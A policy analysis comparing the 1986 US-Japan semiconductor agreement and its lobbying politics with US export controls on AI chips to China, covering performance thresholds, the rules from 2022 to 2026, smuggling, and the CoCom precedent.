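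South Korean companies also gained, although they had no part in the agreement. Samsung had already entered the DRAM business in 1983 with technology licensed from Micron, and the high prices of 1988 made expansion far more profitable for Samsung, Hyundai and Goldstar. Bown puts South Korea's share of American chip imports at about 8 percent in 1988 and 15 percent in 1989, but the US government changed its import categories between those years, so the size of the increase is uncertain. Flamm's figures on world output, from the research company Dataquest, are not affected by this change.

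| Chip and year | Japanese companies (percent of world output) | American companies | South Korean companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256K, 1986 | 82 | 15 | 2 |
| 256K, 1989 | 62 | 25 | 10 |
| 1M, 1987 | 88 | 6 | 2 |
| 1M, 1989 | 60 | 21 | 15 |

If Japanese companies were running a cartel, they were quickly losing control of the market. These figures may overstate the American recovery, though. Flamm believed that nearly all the 1M chips Intel sold came from Samsung, and that Motorola's came from Toshiba or a joint venture with it. He reassigned those chips when he measured industry concentration, but he does not say whether he did the same for national shares.

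### What the agreement cost buyers and workers

In 1988 the economist Arthur Denzau suggested that the agreement eliminated a job in computer manufacturing for every job it saved in DRAMs, an estimate Irwin calls a back-of-the-envelope calculation. Texas Instruments and Micron together employed only about 13,000 people in DRAM work, so the number of jobs saved was small even before subtracting those losses.

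Gary Hufbauer and Kimberly Elliott (1994) estimated that the agreement added about 2,300 American chip jobs and cost American buyers $1.2 billion, or more than $500,000 a job. (The $1.2 billion matches the Japanese profit figure only by coincidence, because the two estimates measure different things.) They estimated that foreign chip makers gained $835 million, about 70 cents of every dollar American buyers lost, and American chip makers gained $260 million, about 22 cents.

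Flamm simulated a worse case, in which 14 identical companies build 1M DRAM factories expecting to compete, then form a cartel once it is too late for anyone else to enter. By the end of the chip's five-year life, its price is $9.37, compared with $3.77 under competition. Buyers around the world lose about $31.5 billion, while the companies gain only $4.5 billion. The companies gain so little because they make fewer chips, so they spread their factory costs over fewer units and get less of the practice that lowers production costs.

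Flamm calls his result an upper bound because real cartels work imperfectly, and this one, if it existed, lost a large part of the market within two years. His calculation is more useful for showing that a chip cartel can cost buyers several times what it earns its members.

The price floors themselves began to hurt American chip buyers after the shortage ended. Flamm estimates that American prices for 1M DRAMs stayed close to the floors from early 1990, and some Japanese 256K chips seem to have become too expensive to sell in the United States. Johnson, who opposed renewing the agreement, reported in January 1991 that a 1M chip cost $5.00 in the United States against a minimum of $3.90 in Europe, and a 4M chip $30 against $18. He put the difference at 30 to 40 percent, although his examples work out at 28 and 67 percent. American computer makers were paying more than their European competitors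 for the same parts.

### Why American companies did not return to DRAMs

None of the companies that left the DRAM business in 1985 returned because of the agreement. Irwin thinks they were sensible. Growth in the memory market slowed from almost 15 percent a year in 1984–88 to about 7 percent in 1988–92, while the market for microprocessors and similar chips grew by more than 20 percent a year and was more profitable. American companies had moved into products that competitors could not easily copy, and Intel in particular did very well there.

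Buyers still worried about relying on Japanese suppliers, and in June 1989 seven companies announced US Memories, a joint venture to make DRAMs in the United States. Its backers were the computer makers IBM, Digital Equipment and Hewlett-Packard and the chip makers Intel, AMD, National Semiconductor and LSI Logic. IBM offered its design for a 4M chip, and Sanford Kane left his job as an IBM vice president to run the project. Under the original plan, partners would invest $500 million and borrow another $500 million. Tech Monitor reported that chip users would own 70 percent and chip makers 30 percent, and that users would commit to buying a minimum number of chips.

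The shortage ended before Kane could raise the money. The price of a 1M DRAM fell from $40 in June 1988 to $14 a year later, according to Physics Today's *Transpacific and Transatlantic Alliances Emerge in Chip Industry*. Apple and Sun refused to join, and Sun's chairman, Scott McNealy, compared the project to "pouring water on a desert in the hopes of regenerating a forest". Kane cut the partners' contribution to $150 million and the number of factories to one, but he now needed guaranteed buyers for at least 75 percent of the output.

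The venture ended at a meeting in a Dallas hotel on 10 January 1990, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Chip Venture Lacked Money and Customers* (1990). Wilfred Corrigan, its chairman, put up a board showing how much each of 11 companies would invest and how many chips each would buy. The investments totaled less than $150 million, and IBM and Digital Equipment were the only computer makers that would commit to buying a significant part of their DRAMs from the venture.

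Corrigan blamed Japanese companies for talking up their price cuts and expansion plans, though the Los Angeles Times' *U.S. Memories Folds Up, Cites Lack of Interest* (1990) noted that nobody had firm evidence of sabotage. Other Americans accused the Japanese of cutting production as soon as the project was dead. But Flamm found that Japanese companies had been reducing output since the spring of 1989 and that newspapers had reported the latest cuts three days before the Dallas meeting.

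A simpler explanation is that every buyer would benefit from a new DRAM supplier whether or not it had helped pay for it. Joining also meant buying from US Memories even if another supplier had better or cheaper chips. Within two weeks, Intel had arranged to sell DRAMs made by Japan's NMB Semiconductor, and IBM had agreed to develop a future generation of DRAMs with Germany's Siemens. It is striking that companies that had lobbied Washington with warnings about dependence on Japan would not spend $150 million between them to reduce it.

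### Sematech

The government did pay for a different joint project, Sematech, a consortium of 14 American companies set up in 1987 to improve manufacturing methods. Each member contributed 1 percent of its chip sales, and the Defense Department added $100 million a year for five years from 1988. Reason's *DRAM Scam* (1992) put the members' share of American chip sales at 80 percent and described the project as an industrial policy built on sand. The founders had discussed a shared factory but dropped the idea, so Sematech never became a DRAM supplier.

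Critics at the time complained that its technical goals were out of date. In 1990 Physics Today reported that it had just made circuits with lines half a micron wide, which Japanese companies and IBM had already made. An advisory committee asked for an immediate $100 million more and another $800 million over three years, and the White House refused.

Later judgements of Sematech are mixed. The economists Douglas Irwin and Peter Klenow found in 1996 that its members had cut their total research spending by about $300 million a year. Bown suggests that they may have been avoiding duplicate work by sharing results, which would count as a success. But in that case the companies were saving three times what the government contributed and could have paid for the whole project themselves. *Flawed Policy*, a review in Issues in Science and Technology of a later book by Flamm, suggests that Sematech,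 and not the trade agreement, may have been the main reason American companies sold more chips in Japan. The review offers no evidence for this, and better manufacturing at home would not explain why the big Japanese electronics companies changed their buying habits.

### How computer makers organised

Chip buyers had complained since the first price floors in 1986, and one of them, the instrument maker Tektronix, wanted to scrap the agreement altogether. But the American Electronics Association, which spoke for many of them, also represented chip makers. In July 1988 Tandem, a computer company, told the association's board that members urgently needed changes to the agreement, and the board did essentially nothing. CBEMA, a trade association for computer and office equipment makers, could also have argued for the buyers, but it had Japanese members.

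Early in 1989 the chief executives of IBM, Hewlett-Packard and Tandem formed the Computer Systems Policy Project (CSPP). They copied the SIA's successful approach of keeping a small staff, having chief executives do the lobbying and taking positions that all members supported. Other computer makers could join for $50,000. The letter inviting them named the chip agreement as the group's first project and warned that without collective action the government might adopt policies "inimical" to their interests. IBM and Hewlett-Packard, among the agreement's most powerful opponents, were also members of the SIA, the lobby that had asked for it.

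The CSPP soon hindered the SIA's lobbying. When the Senate considered a resolution in 1989 condemning Japan's failure to comply, Hewlett-Packard's John Young told Senator John Heinz that its tone would harm computer makers. The SIA then wanted the government to name Japan a priority target under "Super 301", a tougher version of Section 301 that Congress had passed in 1988. The CSPP called the designation "unnecessary and unwise" and opposed extending the agreement. CBEMA dismissed the 20 percent target as arbitrary. Johnson reports that the trade representative's office found no evidence to support the SIA's case for retaliation and took no action.

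The agreement was due to expire in 1991, and the trade representative's office did not want to choose between the SIA and the CSPP, so it told the two groups of American companies to agree on a position themselves. The SIA wanted to keep the whole agreement. The CSPP wanted at least to end the price floors, but it cared little about the market-share target as long as any new sanctions against Japan did not hurt computer makers.

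Those positions left room for a deal, which the two groups announced in October 1990. The Commerce Department would stop collecting cost data and setting price floors for DRAMs and EPROMs, but would keep a fast procedure for new dumping complaints. The target would stay, with an extra year to reach it. The groups also called the dumping rules a "success" in their statement, which let the SIA give them up without admitting that they had hurt its customers. The SIA probably gave up little, since few of its members still made DRAMs.

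The 1991 agreement followed the proposal closely. S. Linn Williams, the deputy trade representative, called most of the differences "technical matters, not policy". Irwin concludes that the SIA in 1986, and the SIA and the CSPP together in 1991, could effectively veto any agreement.

That is good evidence that companies set the terms, but capture also requires that those terms went against the policy's stated purpose. The 1986 agreement was meant to help American chip makers, and it mostly failed because officials raised the price of a product that few of those companies made. Officials also gave too little weight to chip buyers, who had not yet organised. Once the buyers organised, they took a little over two years to get the price floors removed from the next agreement. Their lobby corrected the worst of the chip makers' mistakes, but neither lobby represented the people who bought computers.

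### Micron and the Korean offer

The Commerce Department came closer to regulatory capture in January 1993, when it rejected South Korea's market-opening offer because Micron preferred dumping duties. Micron had filed its complaint in April 1992 against Samsung (its former licensee), Goldstar and Hyundai. The Koreans had offered higher sales of American chips, a lower tariff, monitoring of their export prices and better protection for American chip designs.

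Micron was counting on the preliminary dumping margins, which the Commerce Department had based on information from Micron's side. Once the Korean companies supplied their production costs, Samsung's and Goldstar's margins fell sharply, while Hyundai's rose slightly.

| Company | Preliminary margin, October 1992 (percent) | Final margin, 1993 (percent) |
|---|---|---|
| Samsung | 87.40 | 0.74 |
| Goldstar | 52.41 | 4.97 |
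| Hyundai | 5.99 | 7.19 |

Micron nearly lost its case. In May 1993 the International Trade Commission split three to three on whether the imports had injured the American industry, and under American law a tie counts as a finding of injury.

One company, Micron, had therefore blocked a deal that might have helped every American chip maker selling in South Korea. The Clinton administration said it wanted deals of this kind with other countries. In the Commerce Department's defence, the dumping law exists to protect producers that imports have injured, and gave officials little authority to pursue a wider bargain. The trade representative's office was freer to act, but no other American chip company pressed it to take up the offer. Perhaps the others did not value the Korean market enough to fight Micron over it.

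Micron kept using the dumping and subsidy laws against South Korean and Taiwanese competitors into the 2000s. Bown points out that the US government was by then working against itself, with the Commerce Department finding that foreign memory chips were too cheap while the Justice Department investigated whether DRAM makers had conspired to raise prices. Samsung, Hynix (the successor to Hyundai's and Goldstar's chip businesses) and Infineon of Germany eventually pleaded guilty, and a Micron executive pleaded guilty to obstruction of justice.

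## How far does the 1980s comparison hold for AI chips?

The 1980s are a better guide to how companies respond to a chip policy than to why a government adopts one. Chip makers asked for the 1986 agreement because they expected to profit from it. Security officials drew up the AI chip controls, and chip makers now have reason to want a looser policy because they lose customers under this one. The purpose of the controls is closer to that of the Cold War restrictions on technology exports to the Soviet bloc, which lasted 45 years even though Soviet agents kept getting around them. AI safety played no part in either precedent and plays almost none in the official reasons for today's controls.

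### What the government says the controls are for

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) announced in October 2022 that it wanted to limit China's ability to buy or make advanced chips with military uses, according to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule to Implement Additional Export Controls* (2022), a client alert from the law firm Thompson Hine. BIS's *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), the text of the AI Diffusion Rule, explains that Chinese military and intelligence services could use AI to make faster and more accurate decisions and to run autonomous systems for electronic warfare. Advanced chips could also help them design weapons, including weapons of mass destruction, and watch citizens on a much larger scale. BIS considered even small numbers of chips dangerous for these uses. It also restricted chipmaking machines so that China could not make its own chips.

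These rules are based on the Export Control Reform Act of 2018, which directs BIS to restrict goods that would add significantly to another country's military potential at the expense of American security. The act also directs BIS to preserve American leadership in science, technology and manufacturing. The two aims can conflict, since officials can defend a sale to China as a way to keep American companies ahead.

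The Bureau of Industry and Security used the leadership argument in January 2026, when it eased its policy on selling Nvidia's H200 chip to China. *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) called the change necessary to secure the "national security benefits of U.S. leadership" in AI, but did not explain how selling the chips to China would help. Several of the policy's conditions protect American buyers. Exporters must certify that sales to China will not delay American orders, and they may ship no more than half as many of a given chip to China and Macau as to customers in the United States. Other conditions require the Chinese buyer to screen remote users and an independent American laboratory to check the chips' performance. None of the conditions concerns how the buyer tests its AI models for safety.

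### The AI safety case

People who defend the controls on safety grounds point out that training the most capable AI models takes large numbers of advanced chips, which only a few companies can make. Training runs huge amounts of data through a model to adjust its weights, the numbers that determine what it produces. A government that controls the chips therefore has some control over who can build the most capable models.

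Some supporters of chip controls want to slow the spread of dangerous AI capabilities. In *Superintelligence Strategy* (March 2025), Dan Hendrycks of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of the data company Scale AI, proposed that governments track advanced AI chips to keep them from terrorists and other rogue groups.

Others want to use chip controls to gain time. Dario Amodei, who runs the AI developer Anthropic, argued in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026) that denying China chips would let democratic countries build powerful AI more carefully without losing their lead. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it also has a commercial reason to want them short of chips.

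A different argument is that control over chips would let governments verify limits on AI training. In November 2025, researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which wants governments to stop the race to build superhuman AI, published a draft international agreement that would cap the size of training runs. Governments would check compliance largely by monitoring AI chips.

Each of these arguments requires something different from the controls. Keeping chips from terrorists means tracking them everywhere, but the American rules concentrate on China and a few other countries. Gaining time helps only if American companies use it to work on safety, which export controls do not make them do. If the controls leave more chips for American buyers, they may speed up AI development in the United States. Verifying a cap on training needs a reliable count of the world's AI chips, and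 China would have to cooperate. The more the controls push Chinese companies towards Chinese-made chips, the harder it becomes for outsiders to count those chips.

BIS came closest to making the safety case in the AI Diffusion Rule. It cited intelligence assessments that AI could help people without expert knowledge make chemical or biological weapons. It also said spreading the technology in stages would allow "the development of safety mitigations" before the most advanced models and the largest groups of chips reached the rest of the world. But BIS listed this as one of several benefits, and the rule's legal grounds were national security and foreign policy.

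The Trump administration declined to enforce the rule, and in November 2026 BIS formally removed most of it, including the restrictions on exporting model weights, as Morrison Foerster reported. BIS's announcement of the change gave only security reasons, and the 2018 act does not mention AI safety. BIS could still justify some safety measures on security grounds, as it did in 2025, because a weapon made with AI's help is a security threat. But neither the rules nor the statute firmly establishes safety as a reason for controls, so officials can loosen the controls without addressing the safety case.

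### A reluctant industry

The American chip industry did not ask for the restrictions on China. In 2018 the US government put 25 percent tariffs on Chinese chips, and in 2019 it required American companies to get a licence before supplying Huawei, China's largest maker of telecommunications equipment. Bown reports that the industry opposed both measures, although it shared many of the government's complaints about China.

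The American chip industry had much more to lose than in the 1980s. More than a third of its revenue came from sales to companies in China, whereas in 1985 American chip makers were trying to break into a Japanese market where they had about a tenth of sales. Many American companies, including Nvidia, now design chips and pay factories abroad to make them, so tariffs on imported chips offer them little protection. The Semiconductor Industry Association also represented different interests by 2020. Its members included chip designers and foreign companies such as Samsung, and it had the support of American toolmakers, which had objected to action against Japan in 1985.

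The 2019 restrictions on Huawei failed at first. American companies supplied only 5 percent of China's chip imports, and Huawei could buy from Taiwan and South Korea instead. The SIA told officials in July 2020 that of more than 50 critical parts in a mobile network, only three might become hard to get if American suppliers stopped selling. In May and August 2020, Washington extended the restrictions to foreign chipmakers and barred them from using American chipmaking machines to supply Huawei.

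Meanwhile, one part of the administration was asking China to buy more. Under a trade agreement that took effect in February 2020, China promised to buy an extra $200 billion of American goods and services over two years, including chips and chipmaking machines. The deal resembled Japan's 1986 promises, except that Washington was restricting sales of these goods to the Chinese companies most likely to want them. Bown called the contradiction "unsustainable".

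He was writing before the AI chip controls began, but the pattern has continued. Morrison Foerster says the government dropped the AI Diffusion Rule amid protests from industry and allied governments. When the Bureau of Industry and Security announced the November 2026 rule, it said that the Treasury Department and the National Security Council had directed and written it. In 1986, by contrast, SIA representatives waited next door during the talks to tell negotiators what the SIA would accept.

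### Who pays and who gains

| | 1986 agreement | AI chip controls |
|---|---|---|
| Who wanted it | Merchant chip makers | Security officials, members of Congress and some AI developers |
| Who pays | American chip buyers | American chip designers and toolmakers, and foreign suppliers |
| Who gains | Mostly Japanese chip makers, then Micron, Texas Instruments and South Korean companies | The public, if the controls reduce military or AI risks; American AI developers; Chinese chip makers |
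| Target | An ally, whose government carried out the agreement | A rival, whose government works against the controls |
| Measure of success | Chip prices and a 20 percent market share | No published target |

The costs of today's export controls are easier for the losers to see than those of the 1980s price floors. The price floors raised the cost of a component, and many computer buyers would not have known why they were paying more. Companies hurt by export controls can see the lost orders in their accounts. By the summer of 2020, the toolmakers' association was reporting $17 million in lost sales to companies unrelated to Huawei. The gains from the controls are much harder to see because they are things that did not happen, such as China building a particular weapon or an AI accident.

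American chip buyers may support controls this time. Computer makers fought the 1986 agreement because it made chips scarcer and more expensive. Today factories have limited capacity for the most advanced chips, so a sale to China can compete with an American order. BIS acknowledged this when it required H200 exporters to certify that American customers would not have to wait. The shortage gives companies that buy these chips a reason to support controls, but that reason would disappear in a glut.

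Japan's position as an ally restrained American policy in the 1980s. The National Security Council opposed trade action, and Reagan mentioned the alliance when he eased the tariffs. China is a military rival, which gives security agencies a reason to support the controls. But Japan's government reluctantly enforced the 1986 agreement on its own companies, while China's has strong reasons to help its companies get around the controls. Washington has to rely on American sellers and other governments to make the controls work.

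AI chip controls also have no equivalent of the 20 percent target. That figure was arbitrary and may have distorted what Japanese companies bought, but both sides could measure progress towards it. BIS sets exact performance limits for the chips companies may sell, but compliance with those limits does not show that China's military is weaker or that AI development is safer. Without an agreed measure, officials can describe either a tighter or a looser rule as a success.

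### Olson's argument

The economist Mancur Olson explained in *The Logic of Collective Action* (1965) why small groups often defeat large ones in politics. Everyone who benefits from a policy gets the benefit whether or not they helped pay for the lobbying, so each does best by leaving the cost to others. In a small group, one member's share of the benefit may be large enough to justify paying for all the lobbying.

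A member of a group gains by paying for an entire lobbying campaign if its own share of the benefit is worth more than the campaign costs. The SIA spent about $1 million a year on its Washington work in the mid-1980s. If a policy that costs that much to win is worth $300 million, split equally among five companies, each company gains $60 million and would come out ahead even if it paid for the campaign alone. If the same $300 million is split among 300 million people, each person gains $1 and has no reason to spend even an hour lobbying for it.

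The 1980s fit this argument well. Five companies founded the SIA, and Micron filed its dumping complaint alone. Computer makers took longer to organise, and their customers never did.

With AI chip controls, unlike in the 1980s, the concentrated interest opposes the policy. A few companies lose large sales, while the benefits are spread over the whole public, including foreigners and future generations who have no say in American policy. If Olson is right, the companies will contest every revision and few people will push back, so the controls should weaken over time, especially in technical details that only specialists follow. Donors can partly make up for the public's lack of organisation by funding research groups and campaigns on AI safety, but those groups cannot offer politicians jobs and exports.

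Olson's argument doesn't explain why the controls exist. The political scientist James Q. Wilson argued in 1980 that policies with concentrated costs and widely spread benefits can pass when an official or campaigner takes up the cause, often after a crisis or scandal. Government agencies also have missions of their own. The Biden administration described its aim as a "small yard" with a "high fence", meaning strict controls on a few technologies. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (Lind and Mastanduno, 2025) quotes a former Biden official who said that the Defense Department, the armed forces and other agencies were all pushing for a bigger yard, and that "every day I fought a battle" to keep it small.

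AI chip controls have organised support from national security agencies, whose equivalents were neutral or hostile in the 1980s. The public's interest is too scattered to have produced such support. But the agencies will defend the controls' safety benefits only where those benefits coincide with national security.

### CoCom and the Toshiba case

The Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls (CoCom) began in 1949 as an informal arrangement between the United States and most of its NATO allies, and Japan joined later. Officials met in Paris to agree on lists of technologies, including computers, telecommunications equipment and advanced machine tools, that members would keep from the Soviet bloc. Each government then enforced these lists on its own companies. CoCom's purpose was military, but after 1986 MITI also used Japan's CoCom licences to check chip prices.

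It is hard to say how well CoCom worked. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who had directed the Defense Department's export control work, estimated that controls had helped give the United States a lead of two to five years in electronics. The department later calculated that the American lead in microelectronics had shrunk from 10–12 years in the mid-1970s to 4–6 years in the mid-1980s because the Soviets were acquiring Western technology. The two estimates for the 1970s differ widely, and both came from people with a professional interest in strict controls. The economist Philip Hanson concluded only that the embargo "probably" delayed Soviet military progress.

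The best-known breach came to light in 1987, the year of Reagan's tariffs on Japanese electronics. American intelligence analysts found that Soviet submarine propellers had become much more advanced. Investigators learned that Toshiba Machine, a subsidiary of the DRAM maker Toshiba, and Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company, had sold the Soviets computer-controlled milling machines. Lind and Mastanduno report that a Leningrad shipyard used the technology to produce quieter propellers, which made the submarines harder for NATO to track.

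Toshiba had turned down Soviet buyers but changed its mind after learning that French companies were selling the Soviets similar machines. The French government excused those sales by saying that the machines were only "slightly above" the limits and that CoCom did not work very well anyway. CoCom's members had the same problem as members of a cartel. Once Toshiba believed that a competitor was cheating, holding back only lost it sales.

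American policy weakened CoCom too. In the 1970s members asked for thousands of exceptions a year, and as Washington requested more for its own companies, other governments did the same. The Nixon administration let an American company sell precision ball-bearing machines that probably improved Soviet missile guidance. American officials sometimes loosened controls to encourage arms agreements and sometimes tightened them to punish Soviet behaviour, which companies called "light switch" diplomacy. After Poland declared martial law in 1981, Washington tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline, but European governments told the companies to ignore the order.

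Lind and Mastanduno expect today's controls to have the same problems, but worse. They argue that the Soviet Union got much of the technology it wanted but used it badly, because central planners rewarded factory managers for meeting quotas, and trying new methods put the quotas at risk. Chinese companies are much better at adopting foreign technology. The Warsaw Pact accounted for at most 10 percent of CoCom members' trade, whereas China is the largest trading partner of Germany, Japan, South Korea and Taiwan. The United States also now negotiates with each supplier country separately, and Chinese companies have stocked up on equipment between one government's announcement and the next.

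They go on to suggest, on weaker evidence, that the controls may be speeding up Chinese innovation. They cite Huawei's 2023 phone, which had an advanced Chinese-made chip, and the AI model that China's DeepSeek released in January 2025. These examples show that China made progress under the controls, but not that it would have made less without them. They also quote an expert who thought a Chinese company might need 3,000 or more of Nvidia's H800 chips to match 1,000 of the better H100s, which suggests that the controls put Chinese companies at a real disadvantage.

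They advise Washington to keep the controls narrow and not to build a new CoCom, because a formal system would force countries such as South Korea to choose between the United States and China. The former export control official Kevin Wolf and the researcher Emily Weinstein want such a system, which they call "CoCom's daughter", so that suppliers apply the same rules. The Toshiba case gives some support to both sides, since equal enforcement might have kept Toshiba from selling, but CoCom's existing common rules did not stop France.

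### Which lessons carry over

Smuggling is the clearest parallel. The 1986 price floors made it profitable to carry DRAMs across the border in car trunks, and a ban similarly creates a gap between a chip's legal price and what a Chinese buyer will pay. Journalists have reported that a useful order of AI chips can fit in a shoebox. Controls on AI chips therefore need continuing enforcement, whatever their purpose.

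The comparison also holds for the entry of new suppliers. When Japanese companies limited their output, Samsung and other South Korean companies expanded. Today the restricted sellers are American, so any gap they leave in the Chinese market gives Huawei and other Chinese chip makers more customers and more money for research. In 2020, Bown raised the alternative of letting American companies sell all but the most sophisticated chips while still restricting chipmaking machines and design software, so that China would stay dependent on American chips. That might preserve American revenue, but it would also give Chinese AI developers more computing power, which controls justified on safety grounds are meant to prevent.

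The 1991 revision is a much less useful guide to AI chip controls. The 1986 agreement had an expiry date, so chip makers and computer makers knew when they had to settle their differences, and any change needed Japan's consent. The Export Control Reform Act has no expiry date, and BIS can change a rule without asking for public comment first. The H200 rule took effect on the day BIS published it. The US government can therefore tighten the controls easily after a scandal, or loosen them just as easily when a chip company or a foreign leader asks.

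According to Irwin, American officials who disliked the chip agreement with Japan still enforced it in 1987 because Japan seemed to be breaking its word. Defenders of the AI chip controls cannot count on the same effect, because China has made no promise to respect them. Washington can therefore loosen them without appearing to let a broken promise pass. The nearest equivalent to Japan's promise is Washington's understanding with its allies. A former Biden official told Lind and Mastanduno that the Netherlands, home of the chipmaking-equipment company ASML, had agreed to restrict its exports only "under significant duress". If Washington starts making exceptions for its own companies, as it did under CoCom in the 1970s, the Dutch government will find it harder to keep refusing exceptions for ASML.

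## Have AI chip controls lasted so far?

The United States has required licences to send advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, through a change of president and several rounds of trade talks. Most of the specific limits have been less stable. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) replaced its first performance limit after 13 months and never enforced its most ambitious rule. In January 2026 it made it possible to license a chip more capable than any it had meant to block in 2022. Chinese companies have also got much of their computing power by smuggling chips or renting them abroad, and BIS did not restrict large-scale renting until November 2026.

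### How a performance threshold works

BIS cannot name every future chip in a rule, so it defines restricted chips by what they can do. Its main measure is total processing performance (TPP). This is the number of operations a chip can do each second, in trillions, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's A100 does 312 trillion operations a second on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is 4,992.

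The October 2022 rule set the limit at 4,800, which both the A100 and the much faster H100 exceeded. But a chip needed a licence only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes a second or more. The second test made some sense, because companies train large models on thousands of chips that constantly swap results.

Nvidia responded by slowing the connections between chips. Its A800 and H800 chips for China exchanged data at 400 gigabytes a second, according to the Congressional Research Service, and the Chinese AI company DeepSeek used the H800 for its language model. Both chips could do the kinds of arithmetic that matter most for AI as fast as the originals.

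BIS dropped the connection test a year later. Its new rule (Bureau of Industry and Security, 2023), in force from 17 November 2023, restricted every data-centre chip with a TPP of 4,800 or more. It also restricted slower chips with a high performance density, which is TPP divided by the chip's area. Without a density test, a company could have sold several small chips, each under the limit, that together did the work of a large one. A lower tier with a lighter procedure began at a TPP of 2,400, or 1,600 for denser chips.

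Nvidia's next chip for China, the H20, had a TPP of 2,368. Its density was also slightly below the limit for a chip of that speed. But neither test measured how fast a chip reads from memory, which matters a lot for running a trained model. Nvidia gave the H20 fast memory, so it was better at that work than its TPP suggested. BIS required a licence for it in April 2025, then approved sales four months later in exchange for a share of the revenue.

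| Chip | TPP, from Nvidia's published speeds | How it fitted under the limits | When BIS first restricted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A100 | 4,992 | It did not | October 2022 |
| H100 | about 15,800 | It did not | October 2022 |
| A800 | 4,992 | Slower connections | November 2023 |
| H800 | about 15,800 | Slower connections | November 2023 |
| H20 | 2,368 | Less calculating power | April 2025 |

Nvidia broke no rule with these designs. A company that knows the exact threshold has good reason to sell the best chip it can make below it. Motorola similarly found a legal way around the price floors in 1986, when it arranged to assemble Toshiba's unpackaged chips in Malaysia. Chinese chip makers reportedly work around the limits too. The Congressional Research Service cites reports that ChangXin Memory Technologies, a DRAM maker, recalculated its chips' features so that they fell below the 2022 limits.

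Delays weakened the controls. BIS took about a year to restrict the A800 and H800, and it restricted the H20 about 17 months after Nvidia announced it. In the meantime, Chinese companies could buy as many of these chips as Nvidia would sell them. They were well placed to stockpile, because conditions that China's antitrust regulator set in 2020 require Nvidia to let Chinese customers buy a year's supply of its processors.

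### The rules of 2023 and 2024

The October 2023 rule changed the thresholds and also required a licence for any company headquartered in China, wherever it wanted to use the chips, so that a Chinese company could not order them through a foreign subsidiary. The trade lawyers Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg (2023) described the package as closing loopholes in the previous year's rules and noted press reports that BIS would update the rules at least annually.

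The next large update came in December 2024, when the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Foreign-Produced Direct Product Rule Additions, and Refinements to Controls for Advanced Computing* (2024) restricted high-bandwidth memory, which consists of stacked DRAM chips placed beside the processor. *Understanding the Biden Administration's Updated Export Controls*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, cites an estimate that this memory accounts for about half the cost of making an Nvidia AI chip. Huawei and other Chinese designers need it too, so the rule was meant to limit the AI chips China could make for itself.

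BIS also extended its authority over products that foreign companies make with American technology, and added 140 Chinese companies and other organisations to its list of restricted buyers. The list left out some important companies, including ChangXin, which leads China's effort to make high-bandwidth memory and was still free to buy American chipmaking machines in September 2025. The memory limit remains in force, but each H200 that BIS licenses for China comes with high-bandwidth memory attached.

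### The rule that BIS never enforced

The AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025 was meant to control where advanced chips went worldwide. It put countries into three groups. The United States and 18 partners could buy freely. Most other countries could import only a capped amount of computing power, though approved data centres could get chips more easily. The last group included China, Russia and North Korea, and BIS would refuse export licences for this group by default. The rule also restricted Chinese access to foreign cloud services and to the weights of the most advanced American models.

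Exporters did not have to comply with most of the AI Diffusion Rule until 15 May 2025 (Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, 2025). On 13 May, BIS announced that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it. The agency had no replacement ready and took 18 months to remove the text from the regulations.

The delay left companies unable to tell which older requirements still applied, because the Diffusion Rule had restated some of them. One of these requirements was the 2023 rule on Chinese companies' foreign subsidiaries. Quartz (2026), citing Reuters, reported on whether Chinese AI companies had used subsidiaries in countries such as Malaysia to buy high-end chips, including Nvidia's Blackwell generation, without licences.

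On 31 May 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (2026) issued guidance that the 2023 requirement had applied all along, because it predated the Diffusion Rule. The law firm Crowell & Moring (2026) said this closed an ambiguity that the rollback had created. The guidance did not require data centres to switch off chips they already had, and it let companies keep servicing them. So the requirement never lapsed, but for about a year exporters had some excuse for ignoring it.

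### Loosening and tightening in 2026

In January 2026 the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) moved Nvidia's H200 and similar chips from presumed refusal to case-by-case review, after President Trump had agreed to the sales in return for a fee. BIS set the ceiling for this review at a total processing performance of just under 21,000, more than four times the 2023 limit, and added a limit on memory speed. The H200 calculates as fast as the H100 and has more and faster memory. Exporters could therefore apply to sell China a better chip than the H100, which BIS had refused to let it have since 2022.

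The Institute for Progress (2026), a Washington think tank, estimated that the rule's terms could allow exports of up to a million chips. That would give Chinese AI developers about four times as much computing power as China could produce itself that year. The estimate covers what BIS could approve, not the number of licences it granted.

BIS then tightened the controls in November. Before that, Chinese companies could legally rent computing power that they were not allowed to buy. BIS had said in a 2009 opinion, and again in 2014, that providing computing over a network was not an export, according to the law firm Wiley's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026). A data centre in Malaysia could import Nvidia chips and sell time on them to a company in Beijing without any chips entering China.

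The new rule, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), requires a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre that the exporter knows will supply a "significant" amount of computing to Chinese-owned companies. The threshold for "significant" is a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 12 million, or about 760 H100s, and data centres that work as a single network count together. A data centre that starts serving such customers after receiving its chips needs a licence at that point.

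Training one of the most capable models takes far more than 760 chips, so the limit is low enough to matter, but it has gaps. A Chinese company could still rent smaller numbers of chips from several unconnected data centres, which would be awkward for training a model but less so for running one. BIS will consider applications case by case, without a presumption of refusal. It also exempts "commercial recommender systems", the software that shops and social media companies use to choose what to show people, and data centres may struggle to check whether a customer's work qualifies.

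The rule requires licences for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where BIS sees a high risk of diversion. American companies operating there are exempt if the exporter reports the sales. Governments that tolerate evasion may also face action under the rule, including import restrictions.

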